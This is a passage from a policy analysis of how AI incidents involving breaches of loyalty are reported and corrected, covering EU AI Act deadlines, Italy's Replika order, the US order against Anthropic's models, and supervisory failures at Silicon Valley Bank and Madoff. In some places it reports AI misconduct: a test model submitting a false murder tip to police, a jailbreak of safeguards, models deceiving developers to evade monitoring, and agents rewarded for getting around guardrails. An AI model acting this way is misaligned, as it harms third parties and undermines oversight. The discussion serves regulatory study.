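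Several people review an alarm before the operator reports a breach. Suppose the fund assistant's monitor raises an alarm on day 10 of a breach, because the share of recommendations for the owner's fund has crossed the threshold. The alarm waits five days in a queue of mostly false alarms. An analyst then spends a week checking that the rise is real and not caused by a change in how the software counts cases. Lawyers take another two weeks to decide how serious the problem is and whether any law requires a report. The operator starts preparing notices to the regulator and to clients on day 36.

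Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that companies have no standard way to classify AI incidents, so one company may report what another files as minor. They also expect that as systems grow, it will get harder to keep alarms sensitive without overworking staff. Automated alarms also miss many incidents. In an analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A client's complaint or an engineer's worry should therefore start the same process as an alarm.

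### When the clock starts

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. They must report immediately after establishing that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. Deadlines are shorter for deaths and the most disruptive incidents. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

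The article does not define awareness. In the fund example, the operator could claim to have become aware when the alarm sounded, when the analyst confirmed the rise or when the lawyers finished. A 15-day limit would expire on day 25, day 37 or day 51. The choice of starting point can move the deadline by 26 days, which is longer than the limit itself.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) also leaves the term undefined. It would give deployers 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident they have identified. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties would pass to the deployer. The draft also encourages providers that need more time to send an incomplete first report, as Article 73 allows, so a company has little excuse for delaying its first report until it has finished investigating.

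The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice came out that September, with comments due by 7 November. At the end of May 2026, the notice still contained only a draft, and it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a final text since. The delay has probably mattered little so far, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and the rules for those start in December 2027 at the earliest.

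A final text could close the gap by starting the reporting period when a competent operator would have recognised the problem. For automated alarms, the simplest evidence of that time is the alarm's timestamp in the log. This rule would give operators a reason to avoid alarms, so it would work only if they also had a duty to run them.

### The deadlines compared

| Rule | Incident | Deadline for first report |
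|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| EU code of practice (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
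| | Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of model weights | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 (frontier models) | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| GDPR | Personal data breach | 72 hours |
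| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Significant incident at an essential or important organisation | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours |

The GDPR and NIS2 deadlines also run from the moment the organisation becomes aware of the incident.

The second set of deadlines applies to the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind some popular assistants. The AI Act itself only requires their providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from the code of practice, which companies can choose to follow. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, providers that follow the code also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They keep the documentation for at least five years, compared with a six-month minimum for a high-risk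 system's logs. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues explain that New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, adopts the same definition. An earlier version of the act tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

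None of these rules was written for fiduciary duties, and they cover some duties much better than others. A transfer of data without consent may be a personal data breach. A companion chatbot that worsens a user's delusions could cause serious harm to health, which under the code includes mental health. Breaches of loyalty are the hardest to fit under these rules.

### Small losses to many people

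Suppose the owner's fund charges 0.2 percentage points a year more than an equally good rival. A client with €10,000 in it loses €20 a year. If the assistant steers 500,000 such clients into the fund, together they lose €10 million a year, and probably none of them notices.

Article 73 would not apply, because investment advice is not on the Act's high-risk list. Even if it were, the operator could avoid reporting in several ways. Under the draft guidance, serious harm to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but this client has lost 0.2%. The test also seems to be meant for physical damage, so it may not cover investment losses. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended, but an assistant built to favour the owner's fund performs as intended. The operator would find it harder to avoid reporting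 if it had promised neutral recommendations in its technical documentation, because the draft also counts a failure to match stated performance as a malfunction.

The Act's definition of a "widespread infringement" looks more promising. It includes an unlawful practice by one operator that harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at once, which describes the fund assistant quite well if its steering breaks EU law. Article 73 sets a two-day deadline for reporting widespread infringements, as it does for disruptions of infrastructure. But under the draft guidance, the article covers only widespread infringements that are also serious incidents, so the harm thresholds would still apply. The Commission could drop that restriction from the final guidance without a change in the law, though a company might challenge the broader interpretation in court.

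The draft is narrower still for financial firms that already have to report technology failures under the EU's financial rules. For their credit-scoring and insurance-pricing systems, they would have to file Article 73 reports only for breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Such a lender would have to report a system that rejected applicants from minority neighbourhoods, but not one that steered borrowers to the lender's most profitable loan.

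Experts disagree about how broad mandatory reporting should be. Sidhu and colleagues describe one camp that wants companies to report every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total. Others object that companies and regulators would get more reports than they could handle, especially if people have to read them all. Narrow definitions cause problems outside finance too. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

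### Triggers for disloyalty

A trigger is a condition defined in advance that obliges someone to report or act. A trigger for breaches of loyalty would have to depend on what the operator does, because the harm to each user may be too small to measure. California's category for deceptive models is a partial precedent, since it can require a report before anyone is hurt.

The most obvious trigger is a sustained shift towards the operator's own products. For example, the law could require a report if the weekly share of recommendations for those products stays more than three standard errors above an approved baseline for two weeks in a row. With 1,000 comparable cases a day, the weekly standard error for a 20% baseline is

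√(0.20 × 0.80 / 7,000) ≈ 0.5 percentage points,

so the threshold is about 21.4%. A rise to 26% would almost certainly trigger a report after two weeks. The second week makes chance alarms very rare. Across 1,000 properly working systems, the expected number per year is

1,000 × 52 × 0.00135² ≈ 0.09,

or about one in ten years, compared with nearly 500 a year for a daily alarm at three standard errors. In exchange, the regulator hears about two weeks later than the operator's own daily alarm would allow.

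This trigger would miss an assistant that had favoured the owner's fund since launch. A second trigger could therefore cover changes in the operator's goals, such as a new weight on commissions in the ranking formula or a new target for the minutes users spend with an AI companion. Operators adjust ranking code constantly, so the law should cover only changes that give more weight to revenue or engagement, and only if the operator has not told users about them. An operator could then avoid having to report a change by telling users about it. A dishonest operator would neither tell users nor file a report, but its version history would contain proof of the change.

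The third trigger is a disabled monitor. The draft guidance already requires providers to notify the authorities before switching off monitoring tools after a serious incident. A loyalty trigger would apply the same rule before any incident, and would also cover raising the alarm threshold. Monitors also fail for innocent reasons, so a provider could only log a one-hour outage but would have to send a notice for one longer than a day.

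These triggers would still produce many false alarms. If each of 1,000 operators had two innocent shifts in recommendations a year, the regulator would receive 2,000 of them. If each report were a one-page notice that took two hours to read and check, the work would take 4,000 hours, enough for two or three full-time staff. If every notice led to a 40-hour investigation, the regulator would need almost fifty. The first notice should therefore contain little more than the figures, the date of the last update and the operator's explanation. The regulator can then pick the cases worth investigating, and check a few of the others at random so that operators can't rely on a plausible excuse.

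The operator doesn't need to tell clients about every notice, but if it confirms that its assistant favoured the owner's fund for a bad reason, it should tell the affected clients at once, without waiting for the regulator to decide on a remedy. Article 73 doesn't require this, because it only covers reports to authorities.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A case from July 2026 shows how long an AI company can take to notice what its own system has done. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade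 logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, though it actually lasted 81 days. They already had the tip in their records, but the website had marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they looked for it only after Anthropic told them about it.

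Anthropic shut down the automated test and added a validation step for future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with others that had "minimal real-world impact". The tip never reached a detective, so it is unclear whether any of the deadlines in the table would have applied.

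The case did not involve a fiduciary breach, because the model had no client, and it happened in an internal test, where no user could complain. A company may watch its paying customers' conversations more closely than its tests, so 72 days is not an estimate of how long a disloyal recommendation would go unnoticed. But a false statement to the police is much easier to recognise than a biased choice of fund, and Anthropic had the records of the test.

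Other evidence also suggests that detection can take months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident from January 2026 that the company found only in August, while it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. An earlier search had missed those transcripts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving incidents. The data come from the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, so the figure measures how long incidents took to reach the public record and is weak evidence of how fast companies told regulators.

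### How much a shorter deadline helps

Suppose the booking agent's steering goes unnoticed for 72 days, as the Philadelphia tip did. The operator takes the full 15 days to report it, the regulator takes the seven days that Article 73 allows for measures, and the correction takes another seven. At 10,000 bookings a day, the possible improvements compare as follows:

| Change | Detection | Reporting | Decision | Enforcement | Response time | Bookings affected |
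|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 days | 15 | 7 | 7 | 101 days | 1,010,000 |
| Report in 2 days | 72 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 88 | 880,000 |
| Detect in half the time | 36 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 65 | 650,000 |
| Detect in a week | 7 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 36 | 360,000 |
| Detect in a week and report in 2 days | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 23 | 230,000 |

Halving the detection time shortens the response by 36%. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to two shortens it by only 13%, and companies would probably resist that change strongly. In a case like Wealthfront's, where the failure to monitor lasted more than three years, the stricter deadline would shorten the response by about 1%.

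Saving the same 13 days matters much more when detection is fast. If the operator notices the steering within a week, the stricter deadline cuts the response from 36 days to 23, again by 36%. A legislature would therefore do better to require frequent loyalty checks first and tighten the deadline afterwards. Without those checks, a very short deadline could even slow the response, because the operator would have another reason to put off "becoming aware".

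## Stopping or correcting a system quickly

After a regulator hears about a breach, users remain exposed until someone changes the system. In the booking example, the regulator took seven days to choose a remedy and the correction took another seven, during which the agent made 140,000 bookings. An operator or regulator can often act much sooner, before anyone knows exactly what went wrong, if the first step is small and easy to undo.

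### From a warning to withdrawal

The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to strongest. The times are estimates for an operator that has prepared for each step. The entries in the evidence column are suggestions, since the law rarely sets a standard for each option.

| Step | Who can take or order it | Time | Evidence that should be enough | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
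| Warn users | Operator, or a regulator through a public notice | Hours | A confirmed shift, even if the cause is unknown | Send a correction |
| Require a person's approval before the system acts | Operator, or a regulator with power over the service | Hours | The same, if the next actions could cost users money | Remove the approval step |
| Switch off one feature | Operator, or a regulator with power over the service | Minutes to hours | Signs that the feature is involved | Switch it back on after a test |
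| Return to an earlier version | Whoever controls the version, which may be the model's developer | About a day for a very large service | The earlier version does better on stored cases | Release a corrected version |
| Freeze transactions | Operator, or a bank or broker that carries them out | Minutes | Signs that pending payments are improper | Release them, though prices may have changed |
| Suspend the service | Operator, or a regulator with emergency powers | Hours to days | Likely serious harm that a narrower step would not prevent | Reopen once the operator meets set conditions |
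| Withdraw the model | Developer, or a government with power over it | Hours | A danger in the model that its safeguards cannot contain | Release it again, though customers may have left |

For the booking agent, the best first step would probably be to switch off whatever favours affiliated hotels in the ranking. A warning would reach users sooner, but general warnings do little to change people's choices. Requiring staff to approve every booking would be expensive. At two minutes each, reviewing 10,000 bookings a day would take 333 hours and require about 42 full-time staff, and tired reviewers might approve everything. The operator could instead ask users to approve their own bookings, as long as it also showed them the alternatives.

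A single company may not be able to take all seven steps. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowledge and control are spread along the supply chain. A start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model can close the app but cannot retrain the model. The developer can withdraw the model but may not know which of its customers' users depend on it. The paper also treats correcting undesired behaviour in autonomous AI as a research problem, with few methods ready to use. An operator that can switch off a feature in minutes might therefore have to leave it off for months.

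### How much evidence each step needs

Acting on a false alarm also harms users, and how much depends on what the regulator does. Suppose the agent steers 3,000 of its 10,000 daily bookings and each steered booking costs the user an extra $20, for a total of $60,000 a day. If the regulator suspended the agent, 10,000 people a day would have to book for themselves. If that took $8 worth of each person's time, they would lose $80,000 a day. Suspension would then cost users more than the breach, even if the regulator were certain the breach was real.

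Switching off the ranking boost is much cheaper. Some users would miss an affiliated hotel that really was the best choice, at a total cost of perhaps $3,000 a day. If p is the probability that the agent is steering users, the step is worth taking when

p × $60,000 > $3,000, or p > 5%.

A regulator could reasonably take this step on the first credible alarm. But the calculation includes only money, so it would be a poor guide for a companion chatbot that might be encouraging suicidal users to kill themselves. Because death is irreversible, even weak evidence could justify suspending that service.

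### Emergency powers

European data protection authorities have used emergency powers against chatbots. Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority temporarily limit a company's use of personal data. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing their messages, so this amounts to a shutdown. The president of the Garante, Italy's authority, can issue such an order alone if the case is too urgent to wait for a meeting. The order lapses unless the full authority ratifies it at its next meeting, which must be held within 30 days. A company that disobeys faces criminal penalties as well as fines.

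This power fits some fiduciary duties better than others. An authority could use it against a company that misuses what users tell it in confidence or conceals what it does with their data. The authority would have more trouble with a fund assistant that handled data properly but favoured its owner's funds, because it would have to show that the favouritism made the data processing unfair.

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act also requires companies that use high-risk systems, called deployers, to suspend use of a system when they have reason to consider that it may present a risk. Reed and colleagues describe this duty as absolute, whereas most of the article's other duties require only care. No regulator has to issue an order first, which could save weeks. But a deployer that never looks for problems will seldom have a reason to suspend a system. The duty, like the other high-risk rules, also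 does not apply yet. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators may need real-time access to logs and possibly the authority to suspend a system themselves.

In the United States, the Commerce Department has used export-control law to stop access to AI models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence before exporting a specified item. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new regulation would need. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. It can issue them only on national security and similar grounds, so they would not help against a disloyal booking agent, but they show how fast a government can act when it already has the power.

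### Italy's order against Replika

On 2 February 2023 the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka, the American company behind the Replika companion app, to stop processing the data of users in Italy as soon as it received the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) sets out the evidence. Journalists who tested the app found that it gave children wholly inappropriate replies. The authority then established that Replika asked new users only for a name, email address and gender, and did not block users who said they were under age. It also cited app-store reviews complaining of sexual content, and a privacy policy that left out essential information about how Luka used children's data.

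The authority needed no access to Luka's internal systems for any of this, because anyone could have checked the sign-up page. An authority can move quickly when a breach is visible from outside, but it could not find a hidden commission or a biased ranking formula this way.

Luka blocked access from Italy, then asked the Garante on 31 March and again on 26 April to lift the order. After a hearing on 31 May, the Garante suspended the order on 22 June, 140 days after issuing it, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). The suspension had six conditions, including an age check at registration, a waiting period to stop children from immediately trying another date of birth, and a way for users to flag inappropriate replies.

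The authority issued its final decision in April 2025, 26 months after the emergency order. EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, reports that the authority confirmed the infringements it had alleged in 2023. The authority fined Luka €5 million. Garante Privacy's *AI*, the authority's press release of May 2025, notes that an appeal was pending, so a court could still disagree about the breaches. If the authority had waited for its final decision before acting, children could have used the app without an effective age check for another two years.

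The Garante used the same kind of temporary ban against ChatGPT in March 2023, over personal data in the system's answers.

### The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

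At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to block both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

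The two sides gave very different accounts of the evidence. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon to operate and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same code.

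Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government never published an assessment that would let outsiders compare the two accounts. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

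The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in three earlier opinions, still on its website, the bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues from the definition of an export that calling remote use a "release" of the technology is "a considerable stretch", because someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code.

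On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new safeguard with the government's help, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Spencer Fane, a law firm that had represented a customer suing over the order, advised companies that the risk was only postponed, because the department had reserved its right to act again.

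### What the two orders had in common

| | Replika in Italy | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Order issued | 2 February 2023 | 12 June 2026 |
| Evidence | Press tests, the authority's own checks, user reviews, the privacy policy | A report from Amazon researchers and an unpublished government assessment |
| Main concern | Children and emotionally vulnerable people | Misuse by foreign nationals |
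| People who lost access | Everyone in Italy | Everyone in the world |
| First relaxation | After 140 days, on six conditions | After 14 days, for trusted partners using Mythos 5 |
| Outcome | Breaches confirmed and a €5 million fine, under appeal | Controls lifted after 18 days, with no independent ruling |

In both cases, the authority was worried about one group of users, but many others lost access because the company could not tell who belonged to that group. The Garante cited the lack of any age check as a reason for covering every user in Italy. If an operator can separate adults from children, or one country or feature from another, a regulator can restrict only the users or features that concern it. Some of these checks would require users to provide identity documents, so operators should restrict specific features or versions instead where that is enough.

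The American order ended sooner, but that does not make its procedure better. Anthropic had a specific technique to block, while Luka had to redesign how people joined its service and rewrite its privacy policy. The Garante also published its reasons, so anyone could judge whether its order was justified, whereas nobody outside the government could properly judge the Commerce Department's.

### The cost of acting wrongly

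The American order harmed people who had not been accused of wrongdoing. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It claimed that every day without the model was eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports, so the case never settled whether the order was lawful.

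The order may also have weakened the security it was meant to protect. The digital rights group EFF cited an open letter in which security experts argued that the controls kept defenders from using the best models to find and fix vulnerabilities. Other models with similar abilities remained available, so attackers could presumably have switched to them.

Some of the disruption continued after the order ended, because Anthropic's new safeguard blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. On the public evidence, a worldwide withdrawal looks like too strong a response to the jailbreak Anthropic described. The government may have had better evidence, and a short suspension while it checked would have been easier to defend.

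### Replika's users after an abrupt change

A sudden change to a companion chatbot can harm people who depend on it, even when the change is justified. The main evidence is *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024), which examines what happened after Luka removed erotic role-play from the app without warning users. The fivefold rise in posts about mental health that Lange cites comes from this study. Lange also reports survey evidence that active users of an AI companion felt closer to it than to their closest human friend.

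The fivefold rise is good evidence that the change upset many users badly, but it does not mean that five times as many users were in distress. People who post in a forum are probably more attached to the app than most users, and a shared grievance can take over a forum's discussion for weeks.

The Italian order did not require this change, since it limited only the use of data about people in Italy, and Luka complied by blocking the app there. But the two seem to be connected. In its March 2023 letter to the Garante, Luka said that one of its responses to the order was to limit sexual conversations to users who were active on 1 February, the day before the order. People in Italy had no access by then, so the limit can only have affected users elsewhere. Luka may have changed the app worldwide because of pressure from one country, or it may already have been planning to. The Garante's account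 of the correspondence does not show which.

The distress that De Freitas and colleagues measured followed a change to the companion's behaviour, so it doesn't show how the Italian ban affected users in Italy. Those users lost the companion altogether, so they may have fared worse. The Garante justified its order partly by the risks to emotionally vulnerable people, but the order included no transition period for them and no way to retrieve their conversations.

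Lange would allow a developer to change a system without users' agreement when the law requires it, because nobody can reasonably expect a developer to keep running an unlawful version. The developer would still have to disclose the change, and safety would have to be its actual reason. A developer that removed an expensive feature to save money but blamed a regulator would breach the duties of candour and good faith.

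### Automatic stops

An operator and a regulator can agree in advance on a limit at which software automatically stops part of a system. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 work this way for single requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and block those that look dangerous. The user receives a notice, and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. This fallback makes false alarms much less disruptive, so Anthropic can block some requests that are probably harmless.

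The booking agent could have a similar stop for patterns across many users. If the share of bookings at affiliated hotels crossed a set limit, the software would switch off the ranking boost and sort hotels by price and reviews until someone had investigated. With detection in a week and the reporting and decision times used earlier, the response took 36 days, during which the agent made 360,000 bookings. An automatic stop would cut this to about seven days and 70,000 bookings, because the correction would happen before the report and the regulator's decision.

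The limit for a stop should be higher than the limit for an alarm, because a false stop affects users immediately. Take the fund assistant again, with a 20% baseline and 1,000 comparable cases a day. If the stop were set at five standard errors instead of the alarm's three, 1,000 properly working systems would together have a false stop only once every few years. If the true share jumped to 26%, the stop would have a 41% chance of working on the first day and a

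1 − 0.59³ ≈ 79%

chance of working within three days. The lower alarm would usually have alerted staff by then, so the stop mainly protects users if the staff are slow or unwilling to act.

Software can handle a ranking boost this way because the safe alternative is obvious. But stopping an agent mid-task can do more harm than letting it finish. If it stops after buying a traveller's flights but before booking a hotel, the traveller has nowhere to stay. If it stops after selling one of an investor's funds but before buying another, the investor may miss a rise in the market. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which tasks the agent may complete, and tell users which ones it will leave unfinished.

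The stop should also run outside the system it controls. Reed and colleagues cite research suggesting that training can reward AI agents for getting around guardrails that keep them from a goal. An agreed payment limit enforced by a bank is harder to get around than one written only in the agent's prompt. If many companies build on the same model, one faulty update could also trigger all their stops at once, and clients who tried to switch to another service might find that it had stopped too.

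### Safeguards that preserve speed

The simplest protection against a mistaken order is an early expiry date. A regulator could issue a seven-day order on preliminary evidence, but would need stronger evidence to renew it. Under this rule, the Commerce Department would have had to renew its order on 19 June and again on 26 June. Anthropic had argued from the first evening that other public models could do the same things, and the department would have had to answer this within a week. A company might wait for an order to expire, so the regulator should be able to renew it if the company has fixed nothing.

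The order should also state what the company must do to end it. The Garante gave Luka 20 days to report on what it had done, but set its six conditions only when it suspended the order in June. Luka said in March that it had already introduced an age check and a waiting period, which matched two of those conditions. If Luka had received the full list in February, it could have worked on all six from the start. For the American order, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* similarly asks the Commerce Department to publish the nature of the threat and the steps that would resolve it. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of House members also demanded the reasons and asked whether rival companies should expect the same treatment.

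An agreed severity scale would help a regulator explain why it chose a particular step. Anthropic is drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scale rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique. The dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about the first of these. A scale for fiduciary breaches could use the number of users affected, the loss to each, whether the loss is reversible, and whether the operator profited. The regulator should set the scale itself, since companies would have reason to score their own breaches as minor.

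Review has to be quick as well. The Garante suspended its order against Luka 83 days after the company first asked for it to be lifted. A reviewer who had not issued the order could hear the company within a few days. The order would stay in force during the review, so the first response would not be delayed. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set standards and a process for restricting the most capable models. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process. A company that dislikes an order has an interest in asking for such a process, but the request is still sensible.

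A narrow order should not restrict the people who can fix the problem. The Commerce Department's first letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Two weeks later, the department exempted those employees from the restriction on Mythos 5.

Users who depend on a system need some continuity when it is stopped. Unless the conversations themselves are the danger, a companion app could keep a limited mode for a few weeks so that people can read and download their history, learn why the service is closing and find human support. The operator could prepare this mode before launch and test it once a year. Businesses mostly need an older model to fall back on, which Anthropic's customers had because the order covered only the two new models.

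Compensation should depend on what the review finds. If the operator breached its duty, it should compensate users for their losses, including those caused by the interruption. If the regulator had no reasonable basis for the order, a public fund should compensate the operator and customers such as Legion. The case is harder if the regulator acted reasonably on evidence that later proved wrong. The fund could then cover customers' direct losses up to a fixed limit and leave the operator to bear its own, as a cost of running a service that so many people depend on.

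## Why regulators with access may still fail to act

In the earlier examples, the regulator had between seven and 40 days to choose a remedy. Real regulators can take far longer, even when they can see almost everything a company does. The Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, and the SEC repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's firm while he ran a multi-billion-dollar fraud. Neither case involved AI, but both regulators already had the kind of access that the 2025 proposal recommends.

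### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits for technology start-ups and had put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had spotted many of the bank's weaknesses. The bank ended 2022 with 31 open supervisory findings, which are written notices that a bank must fix a problem. Officials said this was about three times the average for its group of large banks, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

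| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Noted weak management of interest-rate risk in three examinations, but issued no finding on it until November 2022 |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay customers who want their money; considered downgrading its governance, but decided they had too little support |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
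| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank, then began drafting an informal agreement requiring it to fix the problems |
| December 2022 | Warned senior officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession, after clients had moved out a net $49 billion that year |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting the agreement when the bank failed |

Supervisors had 205 days between the downgrade and the collapse, and did not complete even an informal agreement. If a regulator took that long to act on the booking agent, the agent would make about two million more bookings in the meantime.

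The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review call the approach "too deliberative" and blame a "consensus-driven environment". The new supervisory team considered the governance downgrade in autumn 2021, but an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before, and nobody wanted to reverse that rating so soon. The draft agreement had to pass through the San Francisco Reserve Bank, supervisors and lawyers at the Board in Washington, and the California regulator. They then delayed it while they considered whether upcoming examinations would add anything.

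Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting, though no written policy required this. In 2021, staff told the bank to expect an agreement about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, so assets per supervisor rose by about 41%.

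In the review, the Federal Reserve examines its own failure and partly blames policies that earlier leaders adopted. It admits that the effect of those policies on this bank is difficult to judge. The slow escalation is better established, because GAO, an outside agency, reached the same conclusion.

In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness instead argued that bank examination had come to resemble management consulting, and that supervisors needed to focus on the main financial risks more than they needed tougher rules. The list of open findings gives this some support, since only seven of the 31 concerned liquidity or interest-rate risk, while about a dozen concerned information technology and data security. A regulator monitoring an AI company could similarly make dozens of findings about the company's paperwork and only one about its commissions.

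### Madoff

Madoff claimed to earn steady profits by trading shares and options, but was paying clients with other clients' money. The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, investigated why the agency had missed the fraud and summarised the results for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009). The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between June 1992 and his confession in December 2008. The 2005 version of one complaint, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs.

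The SEC responded to such warnings with three examinations and two investigations, but never verified Madoff's trades with an independent party. It came close several times:

- In 1992 staff wanted records from the central depository that tracks who owns securities, but they got them from Madoff instead of the depository.
- In one later examination, staff drafted a letter asking the brokers' regulatory body for trading data. They never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review.
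- In another, an official asked a financial institution about trades that Madoff said it had handled. It replied that there had been none in that period. The official did not follow this up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.
- Investigators later learned that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about, and took no further steps.

Two SEC offices were examining Madoff at the same time without knowing it, until Madoff told one of them. Staff caught him in contradictions but accepted his explanations. Kotz told senators that junior investigators were "too trusting" and had too little support from their supervisors (The Washington Times, 2009). He found no evidence that improper influence had affected the work.

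The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), a follow-up review by outside experts, adds that the examiners did not understand how Madoff's trades were supposed to settle. The examinations office had no formal procedure for handling tips, and one team believed it might face legal liability if it contacted funds that had invested with Madoff.

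Several private firms, with no power to demand documents, looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest with Madoff. Others did invest, partly because he told them the SEC had examined his firm, so poor supervision left them worse off than no supervision would have. An AI company could use a regulator's access in the same way, by advertising that the government monitors its assistant. A regulator should publish what it has checked, and the law should forbid companies to imply that it checked more.

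### What better access would change

| Cause of failure | Silicon Valley Bank | Madoff | Likely effect of better access |
|---|---|---|---|
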